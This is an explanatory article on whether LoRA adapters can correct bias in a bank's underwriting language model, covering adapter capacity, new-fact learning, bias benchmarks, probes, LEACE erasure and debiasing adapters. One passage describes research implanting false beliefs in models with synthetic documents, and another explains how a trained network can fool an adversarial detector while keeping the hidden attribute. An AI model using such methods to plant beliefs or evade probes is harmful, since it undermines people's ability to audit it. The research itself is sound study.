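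These figures allow a rough estimate for a model that a bank might use. A rank-16 LoRA on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million weights. At 2.0 to 3.4 bits each, it could store roughly 84 to 143 million bits, or 10 to 18 megabytes. If the base model stores 2 bits per weight, an estimate Tan and colleagues cite from earlier research on factual knowledge, it holds about 16 billion bits, and the adapter could hold less than 1% as much. This is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues measured no model larger than 1.5 billion weights. Even so, the adapter has room for many specific corrections, since a written rule for telling domestic wire transfers from international ones takes up only a few thousand bits.

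How much of that capacity the adapter uses depends on the type of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the answers in its training data. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Tan and colleagues hid secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code belonging to a made-up user, and trained the same adapter both ways. With supervised training, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it stored none. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the data, the model guessed it at most 10 times in 1,536 attempts, so it almost never received a reward for the right answer.

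Reinforcement learning did store some information on a different task, three-digit addition, where the model already answered correctly in most attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning could help with a bias if the model already gives the fair answer reasonably often, such as approving an application that it sometimes denies. It's a poor way to teach the model a fact it would never guess.

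### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but researchers have disagreed about this since. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several less favourable results. Across more than 100 tasks on the base-size T5 model, LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points lower than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that on Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of text) and instruction tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. They also found that capturing 90% of the variance in the weight changes from full fine-tuning takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

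The best case for LoRA comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools. Its researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each condition. On instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and ended up at about the same level. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first but then fell behind, and they did so sooner at lower ranks, as expected if they were running out of capacity.

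Thinking Machines conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapters cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and can hold the information in the training data. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than a feed-forward one with 240 million, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference. LoRA's best learning rate was also about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so experiments that use the same rate for both may make LoRA look worse than it is.

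Thinking Machines agree with the other side that LoRA does worse in training that resembles pretraining, where there is a great deal to learn. The two sides disagree about instruction tuning at moderate ranks, and differences in set-up could account for some of that disagreement. Tastan et al., in *LoFT*, still find a gap between LoRA-style methods and full fine-tuning, but they narrow it substantially by changing how the training algorithm computes its updates. Since a better algorithm narrows the gap, lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation for it.

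The two methods can also produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting weight matrices and found that their singular value decompositions, which break a matrix into its independent components, had very different structures. Two systems with the same accuracy on loan decisions might therefore behave differently on unusual applications, though a difference in weights doesn't prove this.

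A small adapter's capacity is probably not the main obstacle to correcting a bias. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt at a problem in reinforcement learning yields roughly one bit of feedback, so a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most about 320,000 bits. In that setting, a rank-one adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, with about 3 million weights, learned as well as full fine-tuning. A similar calculation applies to Christian and colleagues' reward models, which still differed by base model after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. A label saying which of two answers is better carries at most one bit, so even 100,000 pairs carry at most 100,000 bits, while a rank-32 adapter covering every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama has about 84 million weights. It seems unlikely that adapters of that size lacked the capacity to remove the difference,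 and more likely that the data provided little training signal for doing so.

### Learning new facts

Tests with random tokens measure how much an adapter can store after very long training, but facts seem to fill it much sooner in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on an invented phone book, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. At each rank, accuracy stayed steady up to a certain number of entries, then fell sharply. Higher-rank adapters stored more entries, but a single rank-32 adapter had passed its limit by 64,000 tokens.

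That is surprisingly little. A token from Llama's vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, so the phone book contained at most about 1.1 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-32 adapter on Llama should be able to hold more than 100 times as much. The reason is probably that Back and colleagues trained for only 1,500 steps with eight examples each, a small fraction of what Tan and colleagues used. Back and colleagues also found that adapters of about rank 4 stored the most per weight, while Tan and colleagues found that storage per weight increased with rank. Short training may explain this disagreement too, because the larger adapters may not have had time to fill up.

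The form of the training text also affects how much an adapter learns. Back and colleagues taught adapters the contents of recent research papers, then asked them questions and graded the answers on a scale of 0 to 10. On Llama, the average score was 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on 40 generated questions and answers, and 6.8 after training on a mixture of the original text, summaries, rewrites and questions. The question format had an advantage because the test also used questions.

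New facts can also damage what the model could already do. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question many times with different example prompts, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy in percent on the other questions roughly followed the equation

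accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to reproduce, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

The damage was worst when the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had learned them all. Accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was then 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped training early. Stopping early avoids most of the harm, but largely because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it is little help to a bank that needs the model to learn them.

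Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with LoRA in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They put rank-one adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained them on between 1 and 3,000 facts that the model had got wrong every time. The adapters learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly, and 98% of 3,000 facts when trained on no other data. When the researchers added ten facts the model already knew for every new one, a common way to protect old knowledge, the adapters learned only 48% of the 3,000, apparently because training was too short for so much data.

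An adapter of this kind has about 1.8 million weights. Even at a generous 100 bits per fact, 3,000 facts should take up less than a tenth of its capacity. Training still had serious side effects. Pletenev and colleagues sorted about 21,000 questions by whether the model answered them correctly always, sometimes or never, and counted how many moved to a better or worse category after training. With 500 new facts, the rate of worsening was 19.5% and the rate of improvement was 9.6%. With only ten new facts, the rates were 24.5% and 2.1%.

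Some adapters that had learned ten new facts began to give the same answer to unrelated questions. One answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to a possible cause: after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to give them as answers even where they are irrelevant. If the bank taught its model that homes in one county often flood, the model might start mentioning floods in other counties.

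The original model had also declined to answer 15% of the questions, for example by replying that it couldn't find any information. With nearly all the adapters trained on ten or more new facts, the model stopped doing this. In underwriting, that could be worse than forgetting, because the model would guess where it used to reply that it had no answer.

Mixing in known facts helped somewhat. With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the rate of worsening from 23.5% to 14.9%. But those adapters learned only half as many new facts, which may partly explain why they forgot less. Adding one known fact for each new one is a fairer test because the adapters still learned 92% of the new facts, and it reduced the rate to 20.2%.

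### Does freezing protect old knowledge?

Freezing the base model doesn't fully protect its existing knowledge, because LoRA's update still affects every input. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on the original one. Penalizing harmful changes reduced the forgetting, but a stronger penalty also reduced learning of the new task.

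It is unclear whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) taught several models an invented vocabulary and found that LoRA damaged their predictions on Wikipedia text less than full fine-tuning did, though still considerably for some models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B after both had learned the same amount. LoRA forgot 20.1% of what the model had known on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and full fine-tuning forgot 21.4%. On medical questions, LoRA forgot slightly more, 50.4% against 46.5%. LoRA's reputation for forgetting less may therefore come partly from learning less, though this comparison covers only one small model with adapters only in the attention layers.

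When the problem is missing facts, the bank can often put the facts in the prompt instead. Back and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The model got 42.4% right with the passage stored in an adapter and 70.2% with the passage in the prompt. On another set of questions, about long stories, combining the two worked best. The prompt seems the better place for property values or flood records, which change often and are already in the bank's database. An adapter makes more sense for stable knowledge that the model needs for nearly every application.

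### Overriding and deleting

Correcting an error is harder than filling a gap, because the base model already has a competing answer. The adapter experiments with new facts mostly tested whether the model could answer direct questions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more thoroughly whether a new claim replaces an old one. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and measured belief depth, their term for how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

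Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on each of 24 false claims, which ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each claim, a separate model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the training data.

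After implanting the cake fact, the researchers tested it with more than direct questions. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends indirectly on how hot the ovens run. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns of conversation.

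The model used most of the implanted facts in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer before answering made almost no difference. AlphaEdit, which edits selected weights directly, did much worse. It often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others as they were. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to the variety of the documents.

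Obvious falsehoods were less stable. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. The model still had the old knowledge, and a different kind of prompt brought it out. Similarly, a debiased underwriting model could treat applicants equally when it makes decisions but fall back on the stereotype when an employee asks it to comment on a colleague's assessment.

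The researchers also looked inside the models with probes. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that the stricter probe may have picked up quirks of the generated documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model treats the implanted facts as false.

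In these experiments, the more firmly a claim belonged to basic knowledge of the world, the harder it was to override. By analogy, stereotypes may be hard to override because they appear throughout pretraining text. The analogy is loose because a stereotype is a large set of associations with no single correct answer to replace it. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they list connected beliefs and value judgements as open questions.

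Deleting knowledge is harder still. LoRA can't remove it from the frozen weights, so anyone who subtracts the adapter gets it back. The bank can still hope for an adapted system that behaves as if the knowledge weren't there. Zeng and Lee's theorems suggest that such an adapter could exist, since the target can be any network of suitable size, including one that never learned the association. But as the gravity example shows, training a model to give a different answer doesn't necessarily make it lose the old one. If the bank's concern is fair decisions rather than secrecy, it can accept a leftover association as long as no realistic application triggers it.

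## How is a bias correction measured?

Suppose the bank trains an adapter to make its underwriting model treat applicants equally. It can check the result by testing the model's answers, by looking for group information in the hidden states, or by changing the hidden states to see whether the answers change. Because these methods measure different things, a model can pass one and fail another.

### Testing the answers

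Sentence-pair benchmarks are the easiest tests to run. Each StereoSet pair describes the same group in two ways, such as calling Italians lazy in one sentence and diligent in the other, while CrowS-Pairs changes the group and keeps the description. The model only has to assign probabilities to the sentences rather than answer a question, so these tests also work on base models.

A score of 50% counts as unbiased, but it doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. A model that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the pairs and its opposite in the other half would get the same score. A model may also prefer a sentence simply because its words are more common. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined both benchmarks, along with two tests of how models interpret pronouns, and found that it is often unclear what such benchmarks measure. An adapter can also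 bring the score to 50% without changing any loan decisions.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests answers instead. For *BBQ*, Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about nine kinds of social bias in the United States and expanded them into 58,492 questions. In one example, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds a sentence that gives the answer. Each template also has an opposite question (who is good at maths?), so that a model that tends to name the girl in response to either question isn't mistaken for one that stereotypes her.

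The bias score, as *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, starts from the share of stereotyped answers among all answers other than "unknown". Rescaled so that zero means no bias, it is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the bias score is s multiplied by the share of wrong answers. If a model answers "unknown" to 98 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotyped answer to the other two, its score is only 0.02, although every guess was stereotyped. A model that picks people at random also scores close to zero. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of "vacuous neutrality" in small models, therefore reports how well each model answers alongside its bias score.

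The disambiguated questions detect overcorrection. An adapter that taught the model to answer "unknown" to everything would score 100% on the ambiguous half of the questions and 0% on the disambiguated half. The disambiguated questions can also show a stereotype overriding the evidence. The models Parrish and colleagues tested, which are now old, were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched the stereotype.

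Matched applications, which differ only in the applicant's name, are closer to the bank's own work. But equal approval rates don't prove that the name has no effect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the model approves only the White-named version in 40 and only the Black-named version in another 40. The approval rates are equal, but the decision differed between the two versions in 80 pairs. The bank should count the changes in each direction, and run some applications twice unchanged to see how often the decision varies anyway. Names also carry other signals, such as age and social class, so the bank needs to test many names for each group.

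The gap in true-positive rates measures something different. For each group g, the true-positive rate is the share of deserving applicants whom the model approves:

TPR(g) = P(approved | would repay, group g)

The gap is the difference between two groups. When there are more than two possible answers, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, square the gap for each answer, average the squares and take the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. A model that ignores names can still have a large gap if it relies on addresses, and a test with matched names wouldn't reveal it. The measure's weakness is that it depends on knowing which applicants are deserving, and the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. If it uses its past approvals as the right answers instead, it measures fairness against decisions that may have been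 unfair.

### Explicit and implicit tests

Most of the tests above are fairly obviously about a group. Models trained to avoid offensive answers may do well on them but behave differently when the subject is less obvious. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, give the example of GPT-4, which correctly declined to pick a person on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test modelled on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each.

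If the names are Julia and Ben and the words concern weddings and offices, the score is

(wedding words / all words given to Julia) + (office words / all words given to Ben) − 1

When a model assigns 3 of 7 wedding words to Julia and 6 of 7 office words to Ben, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. In one example, GPT-4 reached the maximum score of 1 by assigning all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the test on newer models with medical material and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials.

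Such a score is hard to interpret. The prompt asks for a group label after every word, with no neutral option, so the model may be predicting which pattern the user expects. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version measures, and Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions directly. Reasoning before answering reduces the bias in some cases, so the bank should test its model with the reasoning settings it will use on real applications.

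To connect associations with behaviour, Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people and then assign the people to two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. A one-point increase in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. That figure may be too high, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt and could have stayed consistent with the list it had just written. The decision task also deliberately mirrors the word test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make it less realistic.

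GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no, so a test should match how the model will be used. A bank that decides each application separately should test its model that way, but one that ranks applicants for a limited number of loans should test comparisons as well.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) left race out of the prompt in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They showed twelve models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English ("I be so happy" against "I am so happy") and asked about the person who wrote them. In hypothetical trials where one such text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first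 group and 22.8% of the second.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3 most associated them with adjectives that scored 0.22 on a favorability scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-3.5's adjectives scored 1.05. The adjectives the models associated with the dialect stayed at about −1.1. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but a test that only asked direct questions would have overstated the improvement.

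Some of the tweets were translations of each other, while others were unrelated and could also differ in topic. Hofmann and colleagues pool the two sets because the results were similar. The bank could use the stricter version by taking the letters in which applicants explain a late payment, rewriting them in another dialect without changing the content, and checking whether the decisions change.

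### What a probe can read

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether a bias is gone or only suppressed, so they also look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. The bank might run 10,000 applications through the model, save the hidden state of each application's last token at some layer, and label each hidden state with the applicant's group. It then trains the probe on some of the hidden states to predict the group, and tests it on the rest. The separate test set is essential because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily memorise its training examples.

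Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of the applicants are White, a probe that always predicts "White" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each group, here (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, which is chance level for two groups. A useful check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. It should then score about 50%, and a higher score points to a mistake in the procedure.

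A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the group. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied models that classify the sentiment of tweets. In one experiment, 80% of the positive tweets came from men and 80% of the negative ones from women, so a probe could have predicted gender from sentiment. To avoid this, they trained and tested the probe on data with equal proportions of positive and negative tweets from each gender. Income could also correlate with the group in loan files, so the bank would need to match the groups on income.

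Their main experiment was about who should judge a correction. In adversarial training, a classifier called the adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from the hidden state while the rest of the network learns to do its task and make the adversary fail. The network minimises

task loss − adversary's loss

Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training to hide tweet writers' race from a sentiment classifier. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary identified race correctly 49.0% of the time, which is about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier to predict race, using the same design and data as the adversary. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training.

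The reason is probably that the network kept changing while the adversary trained. The network only had to defeat that one adversary, and it could do this by changing how it encoded race without removing it. The new classifier was trained on a fixed encoding and had time to learn it. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. Adversarial training did help, since a new classifier had reached 64.5% on a network trained without it. But any module trained to hide an attribute, including the gates of Masoudian and colleagues, needs to be tested with a new probe.

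Even a new probe can miss information if it is too simple. A linear probe can only add up the numbers in the hidden state with fixed weights. Iskander and colleagues tried to recover gender from word vectors that earlier methods had altered to remove it. After one of these methods, a linear classifier was right 55% of the time and a nonlinear one 94%. After another, the figures were 54% and 93%. After their own method, which trains against nonlinear classifiers, the nonlinear classifier was still right 70% of the time. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the information isn't available in linear form.

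A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because the model may represent a name without using it in the decision.

### Exact linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) presents least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method with a mathematical guarantee, at least for linear probes. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every group.

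The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe computes c + w·h from the hidden state h, and training minimises a loss L. The usual losses are convex, which means that averaging the predictions within a group can't increase the average loss. If μ(z) is the average hidden state of group z and μ is the average over everyone, then

E[L(c + w·h, z)] ≥ E[L(c + w·μ(z), z)] = E[L(c + w·μ, z)]

The last step uses the equal averages. The remaining expression is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same prediction, so no choice of w can achieve a lower loss.

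LEACE makes the averages equal by rescaling the hidden states so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, deleting the part that correlates with the group, and then undoing the rescaling. This changes the hidden states less than any other linear edit that makes the averages equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two groups. A vector of 4,096 numbers therefore keeps at least 4,095 dimensions.

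The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes, and *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from such probes without doing other damage is generally infeasible. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages. Even a linear score can sometimes separate the groups, because the theorem covers convex losses but not ranking, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes. For example, suppose everyone in group A scores 0, while nine in ten people in group B score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen member of B ranks above a member of A 90% of the time.

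Equal overall averages can also hide differences within a category. One group's average might be higher among approved applicants and lower among denied applicants, so that the two differences cancel out. This may explain a result in *LEACE*, which erased gender from BERT's representations of online biographies and measured the true-positive-rate gap of a classifier that predicted each person's occupation. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158, which reversed about two-thirds of the improvement. A linear probe would have failed to detect gender both times. If the bank erases a direction and later retrains the output head, it should measure the gap again.

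### Does the model use the information?

A causal test changes a hidden state and measures how the answer changes. The bank could steer its model as Tripathy and Buckmann did, by adding the average difference between the two groups' hidden states to the model's hidden state while it reads a new file. If the decision changes, later layers respond to that direction. Steering can also remove a direction, and *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, for hidden states whose coordinates have zero average, equal variance and no correlation with one another.

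Almost any sufficiently large change will affect the output. If the bank adds ten times the average difference between groups, it may push the model into a state that no real application produces, and a denial may then show only that the change disrupted the model. It helps to keep the change within the range found in real applications and to check that the model still writes sensible text and answers unrelated questions correctly, but these precautions don't prove that real applications would produce the same state.

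A control is also necessary. *LEACE* erased information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured how badly the model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The original model scored 0.69. Erasing random directions left the score at 0.69, while erasing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73, so the model evidently does rely on parts of speech. An older, cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24. Guessing from word frequencies alone scores 2.90, so much of the cruder method's effect must have come from damage to other information. A bank that used a crude method to erase information about race could likewise conclude that race mattered much more than it did.

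Random directions may be too easy a control, however. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that many random directions hardly affect later layers. They instead used differences between two hidden states that the model had produced on unrelated text, which are more likely to lie in directions that affect its computation. For the bank, a suitable control would be the difference between the hidden states for two applicants from the same group.

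Activation patching, which Yahia and colleagues used to compare base and post-trained models, replaces a hidden state with one from another run. The bank could run the White-named version of a file, save the hidden state at one layer, and insert it while the model reads the Black-named version. If the decision changes, that state carries a difference that affects the outcome. Although the model produced the inserted state, that state may not naturally occur with the rest of the second run. Minder and colleagues had this problem when they put parts of a base model's hidden states into its fine-tuned version. In Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the hidden states so much that replacing them along almost any direction did damage, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the direction under study.

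Probes and causal tests can also point to different layers. Linear probes predict parts of speech most accurately from BERT's earlier layers, but erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. Placing an adapter where probe accuracy is highest might therefore mean choosing the wrong layer.

### Comparing the base and adapted models

The bank also has the model from before the correction, and can compare the two directly. It can't simply subtract one bias measurement inside the model from another, though, because fine-tuning may shift and stretch the whole space of hidden states. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, get round this by describing each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences:

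r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a₁₀₀₀)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two sentences' vectors. Each model computes its own vectors, but the first number in every list is the similarity to the first anchor, and so on, so the lists are comparable. Jeliński and colleagues then measure whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. Subtracting the original model's result from the adapted model's gives the shift, ΔB. A negative ΔB means that sentences about the group have moved towards the negative sentences.

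They tested this on versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma fine-tuned on harmful and harmless text in different proportions. ΔB fell as output bias rose, and the correlation was significant in 15 of 18 settings. On a stereotype benchmark, the correlation for Llama was −0.84 with full fine-tuning and −0.75 with LoRA. For Gemma, it was −0.34 with full fine-tuning and −0.14 with LoRA, and the LoRA result wasn't significant. The method takes about three minutes per model, compared with up to two and a half hours for the slowest benchmark.

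A bank with a LoRA adapter can use this method as a low-effort warning, but for little else. A ΔB of zero means only that the adapted model looks about as biased as the original. The bias in these experiments came from deliberately harmful text, and Jeliński and colleagues leave open whether the method would detect the effects of ordinary training, such as training on loan files. They also say that it can't identify which groups are affected, and that a small shift is not evidence of safety. Researchers disagree about whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in its answers.

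A large difference between the two models can also mislead. Minder and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in hidden states over the first five tokens. That difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. They added it to the hidden states of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and the model wrote about baking cakes. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only talk to the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

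So if the bank trains its adapter only on mortgage files, much of the change in hidden states may encode the topic of mortgages, even when the model reads unrelated text. To isolate the correction, the bank could train a second adapter on the same files without the debiasing examples and compare the two. Mixing unrelated text into the training data would also help. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding even one unrelated document for every ten training documents considerably weakened the traces of the training topic, though the models sometimes learned the intended content less well.

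### What a probe score of 58% means

Suppose that after the bank trains its adapter, a new linear probe predicts the applicant's race from the last token's hidden state with 58% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

How much the probe's 58% accuracy means depends on the number of test applications. With 100, half from each group, the standard error at chance is 5 percentage points, and 58% could easily be luck. With 1,000, it is about 1.6 points, so 58% is five standard errors above chance. In that case, the hidden states almost certainly contain something that correlates with race, and the bank can't say it has removed all such information. The bank should then match the groups on income and location and retrain the probe to see whether the signal is about race or something else in the files.

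The 58% average may also hide very different situations. The probe might be slightly better than chance for every applicant, or it might identify 16% of applicants with certainty, perhaps those with the most distinctive names, and guess for the rest (0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 50% = 58%). On average, a hidden state carries about 0.02 bits of information about race in the first case and 0.16 bits in the second. Checking the probe's confidence for each applicant would help distinguish the two cases.

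The probe's score on the base model also matters. A fall from 85% to 58% would suggest that the adapter has hidden most of what a linear probe can read. If the base model already scored 58%, the adapter has probably changed the hidden states little, even if it has changed the answers. In both cases, 58% is a minimum, because a nonlinear probe, or one at another layer, might score much higher.

None of this shows that the model discriminates. To test that, the bank needs to erase the direction the probe found, compare the effect with that of erasing other realistic directions, and rerun its matched applications. If the decisions stay the same and the nonlinear probe does no better, the bank can say that it found a weak trace of race at one layer and no sign that the trace affects the tested decisions. If the approval gap changes, even a signal as weak as 58% matters.

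## How well do debiasing adapters work?

Engineers train a debiasing adapter to reduce a bias rather than to perform a task. To make one for its underwriting model, the bank would insert adapters into the frozen language model and train them on text with swapped group words, or against an adversary trained to detect the protected attribute. It would then train a second module, usually another adapter, on its loan files. Researchers have tested versions of this method since 2021, but mostly on BERT and GPT-2, which are much older and smaller than the models a bank would choose now.

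### Training on swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation needs only a large text collection and a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she". A program finds each sentence that contains a listed word and adds a copy with the other word, so "He is a doctor" also produces "She is a doctor". The adapters then train on both sentences with the model's ordinary word-prediction objective. This objective doesn't penalise bias, but because "doctor" now appears equally often with either pronoun, linking doctors to men no longer helps the model predict the text.

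Lauscher and colleagues introduced this method for adapters under the name ADELE. They took a third of a corpus like the one BERT was pretrained on (English Wikipedia and a collection of books), swapped words from 193 pairs, and trained only the adapters on the resulting set of about 105 million sentences.

One of their tests measures how much a profession changes the probability of a gendered word. In a sentence that pairs "man" with "mechanic", for example, the score for "man" is

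log [P("man" with the profession visible) / P("man" with the profession hidden)]

and the bias is the score for the male word minus the score for the matching female word. Over 2,700 sentence pairs, the average bias fell from 1.33 to 0.39. The effect even carried over to another language. When Lauscher and colleagues trained the adapters on a multilingual BERT using only English text, the average bias in German fell from 1.10 to 0.67.

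The adapters can overshoot, as shown by a different test of whether male words lie closer than female words to terms for science, as opposed to art. BERT's effect size was 0.79, which was not statistically significant. Adding the adapters changed it to −0.98, reversing the association.

Lauscher and colleagues also tested the adapters on tasks, including one where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is about a woman who bought a car and the second about a physician who bought a car, the right answer is "neither". BERT gave that answer for 1.0% of nearly two million such pairs. The debiased version gave it for 12.7%, a large relative improvement that still left 87% of the pairs wrong. Debiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs only slightly, from 84.8% to 84.1%.

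In that experiment, the researchers had retrained the whole model on the task, including the debiasing adapters, and this gradually undid the correction. The model kept much of the benefit after 10,000 task examples but had lost most of it after 25,000. So they froze both BERT and the debiasing adapters and trained a new task adapter on top. The share of right answers on the biased pairs rose to 55.7%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 81.3%. This seems to support keeping the debiasing adapter frozen, but there was no control with a task adapter on plain BERT, so some of the improvement may come from training fewer weights on the task.

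### Training against an adversary

Balanced word associations don't stop a model from encoding who wrote a text. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, tried to hide that information while leaving the language model frozen. Their method, DAM, has three training stages:

1. They train a task adapter in the usual way.
2. For each protected attribute, they train a separate debiasing adapter against an adversary, without using the task.
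3. They freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer, which uses attention to combine the adapters' outputs in a weighted average. This layer trains on the task and against the adversaries together.

Keeping the modules separate lets a user turn off the correction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender for a query about becoming a CEO but may need it for one about early symptoms of pregnancy.

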